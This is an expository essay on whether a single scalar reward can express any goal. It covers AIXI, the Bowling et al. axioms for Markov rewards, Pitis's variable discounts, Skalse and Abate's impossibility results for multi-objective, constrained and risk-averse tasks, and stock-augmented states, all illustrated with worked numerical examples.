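aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step of the agent's life. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, produce exactly the observations and rewards in question, including all those received so far. AIXI therefore drops any program whose output has not matched what it received, and gives more weight to the shorter programs that remain. For each possible action, it adds up the rewards in every possible future and averages the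 totals using these weights, assuming that it will also choose the best action at each later step. It then takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose two programs are left, one 5 bits long in which only a red button gives reward, and one 7 bits long in which only a blue button does. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/128, so AIXI gives the first a probability of 0.8 and presses red. If no reward comes, it drops that program and presses blue from then on. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because it tries an uncertain action whenever the knowledge gained is likely to bring enough reward later.

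Nobody can run AIXI, because its formula requires knowing which programs reproduce the history. Some programs run forever, and as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains, there is no general method for telling whether a program will halt. The complexity K is incomputable for the same reason, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either. Hutter also devised a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs, but it is too slow to use, since there are more than 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits.

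Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still treat AIXI as the best-understood upper limit on machine intelligence. AIXI gets the most reward on average across environments, under the weights it gives them, but not necessarily in each one. Those weights depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this dependence undermines earlier claims that AIXI is objectively optimal.

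Both the measure and AIXI assume the reward hypothesis, so neither is evidence for it. A goal that reward couldn't express would not appear in any of the environments, so an agent's ability to achieve it would not affect the agent's score.

### Is the claim trivial?

A designer can make any policy chosen in advance optimal by giving the agent a reward of +1 whenever it acts as that policy would. If this is enough to express a goal as reward, the reward hypothesis must be true but is of little interest.

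Suppose a chess program gets 1 point for every move that matches a particular grandmaster's choice. Perfect copying earns the most points, as intended, but the reward can rank bad policies above good ones. A program that matches 39 moves and then gives away its queen gets 39 points, while one that wins with its own moves may get none. The designer also has to know the grandmaster's choice in every position, so someone must have found good moves before the agent starts.

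Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining a goal as a way of behaving, because this leaves the agent little to compute. They define goals as preferences about what happens, which the agent must work out how to satisfy. This makes the hypothesis a substantive claim, whose truth depends on what the preferences are like.

Silver and colleagues accept that a designer can choose a reward to produce any behaviour, but they make the much stronger claim that abilities arise from rewards that don't specify them. For example, a reward for collecting pebbles includes nothing about tides or corporations, yet an agent might learn about tides or build a corporation to collect more pebbles. This is a good defence of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, but it doesn't defend the reward hypothesis.

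Defining intelligence as the ability to maximise reward would also make the claim trivial, and Sutton comes close to doing this. In the AIhub interview, he says that a general ability to maximise reward makes an agent intelligent "almost by definition". Under that definition, no experiment could show that an excellent reward maximiser lacked intelligence. An experiment could still show that it lacked language or memory, so the interesting part of the hypothesis is its claim about particular abilities.

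### Can anything count against it?

Even that part is hard to test. If an agent trained on a single reward in a large simulated world never learned to communicate, a defender could say that the world was too simple, that it didn't demand communication, or that the learning algorithm was too weak. Silver and colleagues don't specify how rich an environment has to be, and they allow that a good agent may need "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". Their evidence comes from board games, Atari games and robots that learned to grip objects. They concede that these settings are far narrower than the environments animals face.

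A better test would use the claim that the choice of reward hardly matters. Researchers could train the same agent in the same world on several unrelated rewards and predict beforehand which abilities should appear each time. If rewards for collecting pebbles, staying warm and surviving produced very different abilities, that would be evidence against the claim.

Explanations of human behaviour have the same weakness. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas about reward and morality. One example was that people pick up their litter partly because others approve. That may be true, but if they had left it on the ground, one could have said that saving effort was the greater reward. To explain the behaviour, a theory has to identify the reward before the person acts.

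Sutton calls the single-number reward his "null hypothesis" and means to keep it for as long as he can. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it leaves others to try to refute the hypothesis. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate offer proofs that certain kinds of task, including risk-averse ones, can't be expressed by a single-number Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Precise versions of Sutton's hypothesis can therefore be refuted, though his original wording may be too loose for that.

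### Abilities learned from text

In 2021, Silver and colleagues considered whether something other than reward could be enough for intelligence. They argued that learning to predict doesn't tell an agent how to act, and that a system trained to imitate people may be limited to what people already do. A record of squirrels collecting nuts, for instance, is unlikely to contain the information an agent would need to build a nut harvester.

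Language models have since made this argument harder to defend. In their main training, they learn to predict the next word of human text, with no reward for physics or medicine. Yet Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, acknowledge that a single model can now write poetry, solve physics problems and diagnose illnesses. They also admit that earlier reinforcement learning agents succeeded at games but never moved beyond simulations with clear rewards to open-ended real-world problems.

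The hypothesis is that reward is sufficient, not that it is necessary, so none of this strictly refutes it. But it does weaken the case that reward explains these abilities, because a system can learn a great deal about physics without needing that knowledge to get reward.

Silver and Sutton reply that training on human text limits how far a model can progress. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and people moved past such ideas only by testing them against the world. Training on human ratings has a similar limit, because a rater who underrates a good idea won't reward it. For further progress, they want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians. It then generated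 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof went beyond its human examples but began with them, so it is better evidence for combining human examples with reward than for using reward alone. Most leading models now combine the two. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning tasks, have over the past year begun to match and overtake text prediction in their use of computing power. They also cite new mathematics by AI systems, including a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids. Today's models are evidently not limited to what humans already know, but it is unclear how far they would have got without human text.

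AIXI may help explain why combining prediction with a goal works. Genewein and colleagues note that a predictor can in principle do most of what AIXI does, and that training on huge amounts of text can be seen as roughly approximating that predictor. The agent still needs a goal to choose actions based on its predictions.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) links the company to the ideas in his paper with Sutton and says its first funding round was reportedly about one billion dollars.

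### Where goals come from

One objection is that a theory of intelligence that starts with a given reward leaves out how people form, revise and give up goals. Hanson raised a version of this objection in the AIhub interview, saying that people write, sing and dance for rewards that "seem non-existent".

Sutton answers that agents form goals by learning what leads to reward. A good chess player, for instance, learns to value a safe king long before the game is won. A scientist who wins a grant feels good because they now expect life to be easier, even if the grant isn't itself a reward. Sutton also thinks human reward probably includes intrinsic motivation, such as a wish to understand the world for its own sake.

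This accounts for goals that serve some further goal, but it doesn't explain where the final reward comes from. For animals, Silver and colleagues appeal to evolution, which favours whatever drives help an animal to reproduce. People have little control over what they find rewarding. In the discussion that Taha describes, Sutton and Haas observed that someone who likes pizza can't simply decide to dislike it. For a machine, the designer has to supply the reward. Silver and colleagues give little guidance on which one to choose, because they argue in the 2021 paper that almost any reward would produce intelligence. But a designer who wants a clean kitchen needs a reward that leads the agent to clean it, and an intelligent agent might collect pebbles instead.

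Silver and Sutton (2025) still think that a single reward may be sufficient to produce broad intelligence, but they acknowledge that an agent pursuing one fixed signal doesn't look like an assistant that users can direct. They suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or use exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. It would then be adjusted over time according to how satisfied the user is.

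Their proposal also changes the role of human feedback. In 2021, Silver and colleagues had suggested using feedback such as thumbs-up ratings, questionnaires and spoken remarks for goals that are hard to define. Silver and Sutton now distinguish between judging an action in advance and reporting its results. For example, an expert can read a cake recipe and guess whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton prefer the second kind of feedback because it measures the effect of the agent's action.

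Under this arrangement, the agent's goal can change as it learns about the user. Silver and Sutton note that the user's feedback can still be viewed as a single overall reward, which the agent maximises by constructing a more detailed reward from heart rates or exam results. They expect people's complaints to correct many mistakes in the detailed reward, but say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment with what people want.

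## The view that reward suffices under stated conditions

Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences about what happens. They proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms. Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility. The fifth is new and concerns time.

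The preferences are over histories, or gambles over histories, and are defined without reference to the environment. The environment only limits which histories the agent can bring about. To rank two policies, Bowling and colleagues compare the gambles over histories that each policy produces in its first n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if its gamble is at least as good from some n onwards.

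Abel, one of the four authors, now describes this as one reasonable choice among several, in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026). This choice can leave policies unranked. If one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the policy with the higher undiscounted total changes at every step, so neither policy is better and they aren't equal.

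### The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Suppose a diner likes pizza best, then curry, then soup.

Completeness rules out being unable to compare two options. A diner offered pizza or curry, for example, must prefer one or be equally happy with both.

Transitivity rules out cycles. A diner who prefers pizza to curry and curry to soup must also prefer pizza to soup.

Independence requires the diner to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the kitchen has closed, in which case the diner gets soup whatever the order. A diner who prefers pizza to curry should still order pizza. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that the random outcome is already settled but nobody has seen it. The order then matters only if the kitchen is open, and in that case the diner wants pizza.

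Continuity requires that some chance of pizza, with soup otherwise, be exactly as good to this diner as getting curry for certain. Suppose this chance is 60%.

These four axioms hold exactly when one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If soup has a utility of 0 and pizza 1, curry must have 0.6. An even chance of curry or soup is then worth 0.3, so the diner should prefer a 40% chance of pizza with soup otherwise, which is worth 0.4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but once they are fixed, the preferences determine every other utility.

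Continuity fails if some outcome is infinitely bad. A diner who would refuse a better meal at any risk of a fatal allergic reaction, however tiny, has no break-even point. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that such preferences call for a ranked list of numbers instead of one. (Most people do drive to restaurants, which suggests that they can live with continuity.)

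### A reward that depends on the whole history

Applied to histories instead of dinners, the four axioms give every history h a utility, u(h). A reward follows at once. When a step t (an observation and an action) comes after h, let the reward be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If each reward is the change in the history's utility, the rewards always add up to the final utility minus the starting one. For example, if the utility goes from 0 to 2, then to 1, then to 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. An agent that maximises expected total reward therefore also maximises expected utility. This means the four classical axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true, provided that the reward may depend on everything that has happened.

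Someone has to compute the reward, which is difficult when it depends on the history. For example, naming the murderer on the last page of a crime novel is satisfying if there was a fair clue in chapter two and irritating if there wasn't. The same words deserve different rewards in the two cases, so an agent that has forgotten chapter two can't work out the reward from the last page alone. Bowling and colleagues point out that the computation may in general require a complete memory, which neither a limited agent nor a limited observer has. Even with only two possibilities at each step, there are more than a billion different 30-step histories.

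Many goals need much less memory than that. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest sufficient memory for tasks of fixed length. Two histories can share a memory entry if they end in the same physical state, if the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and if they remain equivalent after the same step is added to both. But *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), which groups histories in a similar way, notes that the number of groups can be infinite even when the environment has finitely many states.

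Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace reward with a utility over whole histories. They extend AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, to maximise any continuous utility of this kind, and they prove that an optimal policy exists. Working with whole histories requires unlimited memory, but this adds no new obstacle for AIXI, which is already incomputable. A real agent, however, needs a reward that it can compute or receive step by step.

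### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues call their new axiom temporal γ-indifference. Its effect is that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor, γ(t). The factor may depend on the step, but not on which two histories follow it:

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Preferences rank things and don't directly measure gaps, so the axiom itself has to use gambles. It requires indifference between these two:

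- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Suppose a concert is worth 10, a film 4 and a queue −1, and a person compares two gambles. The first gives either the queue followed by the concert, or the film with no queue. The second gives either the queue followed by the film, or the concert with no queue. If γ is 1 for the queue, each outcome has a probability of one half, and the person is indifferent between the gambles despite much preferring the concert to the film. If γ is 0.5, the outcome with the queue has a probability of two thirds, and the gambles are again worth the same. Queueing for the concert is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, the same as the film, so the first gamble is worth 4. Queueing for the film is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the second gamble is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4.

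The axiom fails when an earlier step changes what someone wants later. For example, a person violates it if they normally prefer curry to pizza, but not after eating curry for lunch.

From here the main theorem takes one line. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. Call the utility of the single step t its reward, r(t). Then, for any history h,

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

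This is the discounted return, except that the discount factor can take a different value from 0 to 1 at each step. Conversely, any reward and discount of this form produce preferences that satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have since formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

For example, suppose there are two possible steps, a and b, with r(a) = 1, r(b) = 0 and γ = 0.5 for both.

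| History | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| a, then a | 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 1.5 |
| a, then b | 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 1 |
| b, then a | 0 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| b, then b | 0 + 0.5 × 0 | 0 |

Doing a is always better than doing b, and doing a early is better than doing it late. If γ were 1, the two middle histories would tie.

### Do each action once

Now suppose the goal is to do each action once. A patient might have to take one tablet from each of two bottles, in either order, and not two from the same bottle. The histories ab and ba are both good, and aa and bb are both bad. By the theorem, a Markov reward would have to satisfy

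u(ab) > u(aa), so r(a) + γ(a)u(b) > r(a) + γ(a)u(a), so u(b) > u(a)

u(ba) > u(bb), so r(b) + γ(b)u(a) > r(b) + γ(b)u(b), so u(a) > u(b)

They can't both be true, so no Markov reward expresses the goal, even if a and b have different discount factors.

A patient can rationally want one tablet from each bottle. If the histories ab and ba have a utility of 1 and every other history has 0, the preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Only temporal γ-indifference fails, because the patient's preference for the second tablet depends on which one came first. Bowling and colleagues find the same failure in a related example from earlier work on sets of acceptable policies, in which the agent must act differently in two situations.

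The history-dependent reward can express the goal. It is 0 for the first tablet and 1 for the second if that comes from the other bottle, so computing it requires remembering only which bottle came first. The observation can also include that memory, for instance as a chart that the patient ticks. Taking a tablet from bottle A when A is already ticked is then a different step from taking one when only B is ticked, so the two can earn different rewards and the reward is Markov again.

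So the example refutes the hypothesis only if the description of the steps is fixed. Adding to the description can make the hypothesis hold. The pair of tablets needs only a trivial addition, but for the crime novel, the description might have to include most of the book.

### How much a step can change the value of what follows

The textbook return uses the same discount factor at every step. Pitis had already argued in 2019 that this is too restrictive. His example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps, and then looks for rewards that fit all these utilities.

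With γ fixed at 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the jumping routes imply a utility of −20 for staying on the middle path and −30 for staying on the high one. The correct figures are 0 and 50, so even the order is wrong. No other fixed discount factor below 1 gets it right. This happens because a fixed discount ties the loss from delaying a jump by one step to the value of never jumping. The agent may value these separately, and a discount that depends on the path allows that.

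Pitis starts from seven axioms, four of which are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The most important of the others is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before and just after it acts. He derives almost the same formula as Bowling and colleagues, with a discount that depends on the state and the action. However, his discount can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering.

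Backgammon has a factor above 1, because when a player doubles the stakes and the opponent accepts, everything that follows counts twice. Earlier economists had ruled out such factors because repeating the step forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent needn't have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player repeatedly moves the same pawn to e4.

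Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached the formula from a simpler starting point. To the four classical axioms they add only memorylessness, which means that the past never changes how one ranks possible futures. Each step then has two numbers, a reward and a positive reward multiplier:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

Because of the multiplier, a sequence with a better beginning and a better ending can still be worse overall. For example, a farmer can sell most of the land, which brings in 1 now but leaves a tenth of any later harvest, or keep it, which brings in nothing now. Selling and then getting a good harvest of 10 gives 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. Keeping the land and getting a poorer harvest of 9 gives 9. To exclude such cases and restore a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, which forces every multiplier to be 1.

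Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom amounts to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any number from 0 upwards, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. The three papers therefore give answers of the same form, but differ in how far a single step may shrink or magnify the rewards that follow it. A designer can often avoid this question. In backgammon, for example, if the observation includes the current stakes, an ordinary reward at the end of the game can be twice as large when the stakes have been doubled.

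A fixed discount is also enough if only the best policy matters. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, a unique reward reproduces the agent's optimal policy and its utility. This reward may still rank inferior policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example. That is a serious limitation because an agent that is still learning has only inferior policies to choose from.

### When the preferences belong to the designer

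So far the agent has had the preferences and computed the reward from its own observations. More often, a designer wants something done and the agent has no preferences of its own. Bowling and colleagues cover this case by applying the same axioms to the designer's observations, which may include the agent's actions and things the agent can't see. The designer computes each reward, multiplies it by the discount factors so far and sends the agent the result. In the example with γ at 0.5, an agent that took action a twice would receive 1 and then 0.5, and would only have to add them.

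This makes the theorem more useful, because a designer can keep track of history that the agent doesn't remember. For example, a nurse who keeps a tally of which bottle each tablet came from can give a reward of 1 when the second tablet comes from a different bottle than the first. The reward is Markov for the nurse, whose observations include the tally. An agent that couldn't remember which bottle it had opened would still have trouble earning the reward.

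Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the reward and the discount from the designer's preferences. Suppose the designer is indifferent between a single a and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a followed by a and a one-third chance of nothing. If a has a utility of 1, then a followed by a must have a utility of 1.5. The first a accounts for 1 of this, so the second is worth 0.5, and γ(a) is 0.5. The procedure is quick because the designer answers questions only about single steps and about the same step done twice. But it assumes the axioms hold. In the two-bottle example, it would never include a question about taking one tablet from each bottle.

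### People who break the axioms

Psychologists have shown many times that people don't choose as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. People's preferences can also change as time passes. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but on day 100 take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. A Markov reward can't represent both choices, because putting the same 100 days of waiting before both options multiplies the difference in their values by a positive number or zero, which can't reverse the preference.

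Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. A dieter who eats a cake may still have had the diet as a goal. They claim only that a reward exists if people can express their goals rationally. Pitis cites a review that found little empirical support for discounted utility as a model of people, but similarly argues that a theory of how an agent should choose doesn't have to match how people do choose.

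I'd-rather-have-it-now behaviour is thus no counterexample to the theorem.

It is more of a problem for a designer, who has to infer what people want from their statements and choices. If those statements and choices violate the axioms, the designer must decide which to discard, and the theorem does not cover that decision.

Standard learning algorithms also violate the axioms. Many add a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which helps the agent explore. If an agent picks at random between two actions worth 1 each, independence makes the pick worth the average, 1, but a common form of the bonus at full strength makes it worth about 1.69. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, reconciles these algorithms with the axioms by limiting independence to chance events in the environment. When the agent chooses, the bonus is the value of having options. This approach needs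 further axioms about how the agent chooses, and Pitis acknowledges that one of them is a strong assumption.

### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness is the axiom with the most persistent critics. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) considers someone who thinks neither a career in accounting nor one in skydiving is better than the other. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary for accountants would make accounting better, but often it doesn't, so the careers aren't equal either. Chang concludes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Completeness allows only the other three, so it fails whether the careers are on a par or incomparable.

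A defender of completeness could answer that the person doesn't know which career is better. Someone who is very unsure won't change their mind over a small raise either. The salary test can't distinguish this uncertainty from incomplete preferences, so it only suggests that the person's preferences are incomplete.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish incomparability from indifference, which the completeness axiom permits, and note that the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without that axiom in 1962. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) reports that Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Without it, a family of utility functions can replace a single one, and one option is better than another only if every function in the family ranks it higher. Suppose one function gives accounting 5 and skydiving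 3, and another gives them 2 and 4. A raise worth 0.1 on both functions makes accounting better than it was, but the two still rank accounting and skydiving in opposite orders, which is the pattern Chang describes.

Abel and two other colleagues went further a year later in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a goal expressed as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms, and that designers should ask whether this is appropriate. One of their examples is a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which seem to have no common measure of value.

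*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the bolder argument that completeness fails for any agent shaped by evolution. Its grounds are that grass and grasshoppers thrive in different niches, with neither ranked above the other, and that organisms aim to persist rather than to maximise anything. This is less convincing, because being unable to rank two species doesn't show that either has incomplete preferences. A goal of merely surviving is also complete, since it ranks every outcome in which the organism survives above every outcome in which it doesn't.

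The evidence about people is better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had incomplete preferences, and concludes that a utility function can only approximate what a person wants. The usual ways of collecting preferences don't reveal this incompleteness. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that economists who infer preferences from purchases assume completeness, so they conclude that a shopper who buys three apples and four oranges instead of one apple and seven oranges either preferred that combination or was indifferent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the data that developers use to align AI systems, because raters usually have to pick one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable. A rater with no preference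 still picks one, and developers who fit a reward to the data treat that pick as a preference.

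## The view that one number is not enough

Some critics accept that an agent can learn by maximising reward but want the reward to have several components. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, proposes giving the agent a list of numbers, one for each objective. A self-driving car might receive separate numbers for travel time, energy use, and harm to people, animals and property.

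Someone still has to weigh the objectives against each other. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer does this in advance and gives the agent a single combined reward. Under the proposal, the agent receives the separate rewards and a utility function for combining them. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue in an online post that such an agent adapts faster. It can learn how well many policies do on each objective, so it can switch policy immediately if people change their priorities. An agent trained only on the combined reward has to learn again from new rewards. Separate rewards also make it easier to find out, after an accident, which trade-off the agent made. However, learning from them usually takes more computation.

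A believer in the reward hypothesis could accept all of these practical advantages. The disagreement is about whether separate rewards are ever necessary. Vamplew and colleagues report that after they gave a talk on the subject in 2015, Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Silver and colleagues put it more mildly in 2021, writing that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

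### What weights can and can't do

A designer forms a weighted combination by multiplying each reward by a weight and adding the results, as in the robot navigation rewards. Vamplew and colleagues point out that some reasonable compromises don't get the highest total under any weights. For example, a delivery robot might have three policies, scored for speed and safety.

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
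|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always has a weighted score of 4, while the better of the other two has at least 5. A designer who judges a policy by the lower of its two scores would still choose the balanced one.

Weights also don't single out a policy of tossing a coin before each delivery to decide whether to go fast or carefully. This policy averages 5 on both measures, which beats the balanced policy. With equal weights it scores 5, the same as always going fast or always going carefully, and with any other weights it scores less than one of them. A designer who compares policies by the worse of their two averages would rank the coin toss first, but no choice of weights ranks it above both always going fast and always going carefully.

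Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (earlier titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*), prove that replacing the weights with another Markov reward wouldn't help. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task only if it produces the same ranking. They think getting only the best policy right is not enough, because training rarely finds that policy in complex problems such as robotics.

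Their proof starts by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less because of discounting. The expected return is each of these counts times the reward for that state and action, all added up, so every Markov reward is a linear function of the same counts. Now imagine that a single reward R reproduces a ranking that depends only on the expected totals of the separate rewards R₁ to Rₖ. Two policies with identical totals must then tie under R. A linear function that can't change while k other linear functions stay fixed has to be a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. So if any single reward works, this one does:

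R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The theorem implies that a single reward cannot express the goal of maximising a policy's worst total, maximising the number of totals that reach a target, giving one reward strict priority over another, or maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another. The only exceptions are cases where the rule makes no real difference, as when every policy meets the minimum. Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

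The coin toss also shows why no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. The expected value of a random choice between actions is the average of their values, so it can equal the value of the best action but never exceed it.

### Constraints

The last rule on that list, maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another, has its own literature. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári describes a constrained Markov decision process as one with several reward functions, where one sets the objective and the others restrict the policies. He thinks the problems people want to solve are more often than not easiest to specify with several objectives.

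Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can violate the axioms behind their theorem. Their example has an agent that goes left or right twice, but a taxi example with made-up numbers illustrates the same point. The taxi's goal is to maximise expected profit while keeping the expected safety margin at 0 or above.

| Way of driving | Profit | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −1 |
| Normal | 4 | 0 |
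| Cautious | 2 | 1 |

Normal driving is better than fast driving because fast driving breaks the constraint. The ranking reverses if a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives cautiously instead. An equal chance of normal or cautious driving gives an expected profit of 3 and a margin of 0.5, while an equal chance of fast or cautious driving gives an expected profit of 6 and a margin of 0. Both options meet the constraint, and the one that includes fast driving is better because its expected profit is higher.

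This breaks independence, the axiom that a preference between two gambles should not depend on what they have in common. Both gambles contain the same half chance of cautious driving, and adding it reversed the preference. Continuity can fail as well. If another route had a profit of 6 and a margin of 0, it would be better than normal driving, but mixing in even a tiny chance of fast driving would break the constraint, so no probability would make the gamble exactly as good as normal driving.

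A weighted sum can get close to the right answer. If each unit of safety margin is worth 4 units of profit, fast and cautious driving both score 6 and normal driving scores 4. The correct policy, a coin toss between fast and cautious, also scores 6, so it is among the best. But it ties with always driving fast, which breaks the constraint.

Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on whether the goal is sensible. The constraint permits a fast trip because the coin might have led to a cautious one, but that possibility doesn't make the fast trip any safer for its passenger. Someone who thinks each trip should be safe enough on its own has no reason to give up independence. A taxi firm with a yearly limit on emissions has a better reason to let one trip offset another. However, the year's emissions actually occur, and a meter can track them.

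### Risk

One way to make an agent cautious is to subtract a penalty for variance from its expected return. Bowling and colleagues use a two-step example to show the problem with this. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, here with equal probability. It then chooses between a second reward of 0 and one of 1. Its score is the mean of the total reward minus k times the variance.

| What the agent chooses | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
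|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25k |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25k |
| The same as came first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − k |
| The opposite of what came first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent should always take the 1 when k is below 2, but when k is above 2 it should take the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. The agent must therefore remember the first reward. If the state doesn't include that reward, an agent that acts only on the current state can do no better than always taking the 1, which scores only 0.5 when k is 4. A Markov reward always has an optimal policy that uses only the current state, so no such reward can make taking the opposite uniquely best.

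Economists more often model caution with a utility function that flattens out as the total rises. Skalse and Abate give the example of people who prefer a guaranteed $900,000 to an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing. They prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards can rank all conceivable runs in the same order only if one reward's total is the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A designer therefore cannot replace a reward with a second one whose total is always, say, the logarithm of the first's.

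The case of a discount factor of exactly 0.5 shows how the proof works. An agent chooses forever between step A, which earns 1, and step B, which earns 0. Each choice contributes one binary digit to the return, so the return x can be any number from 0 to 2. Another Markov reward might give a for step A and b for step B. Its return is

ax + b(2 − x) = 2b + (a − b)x

because the discounted weights of all the steps add up to 2. This is a straight line in x, whatever a and b are, so it can't match a curve such as a logarithm. With a higher discount factor, the returns still fill the whole range between the two extremes. With a lower one there are gaps, and Skalse and Abate don't know whether the result still holds.

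Yet the trading agent described earlier earned the change in log wealth at each bet, and those rewards added up to a logarithm. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trader can observe its current wealth, which summarises all its gains and losses. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards can get around the theorem when the past can be inferred from the state, as in a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state. They object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail and that the reward wouldn't work in another environment. That is a fair objection to rewards built around a particular tree, but the trader's reward can be calculated from its wealth alone.

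### Adding the running total to the state

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this idea for many other tasks. They add to the state a number called the stock, which is a starting value chosen by the user plus the rewards received so far. (With discounting, they also divide it by the discount factor at each step, so that past and future rewards stay on the same scale.) The designer then picks a function f that gives the utility of the final stock. Without discounting, the reward at each step is

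f(new stock) − f(old stock)

This is the history-dependent reward from the previous section, with one remembered number instead of the whole history.

Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to collect exactly three apples. The stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, and f is minus the stock's distance from 0. Each of the first three apples earns a reward of 1, and a fourth would earn −1. The same agent will collect two apples if its stock starts at −2, so the user can change the task without retraining it. They also trained a single agent to reach various specific scores in the Atari game Pong by setting its starting stock.

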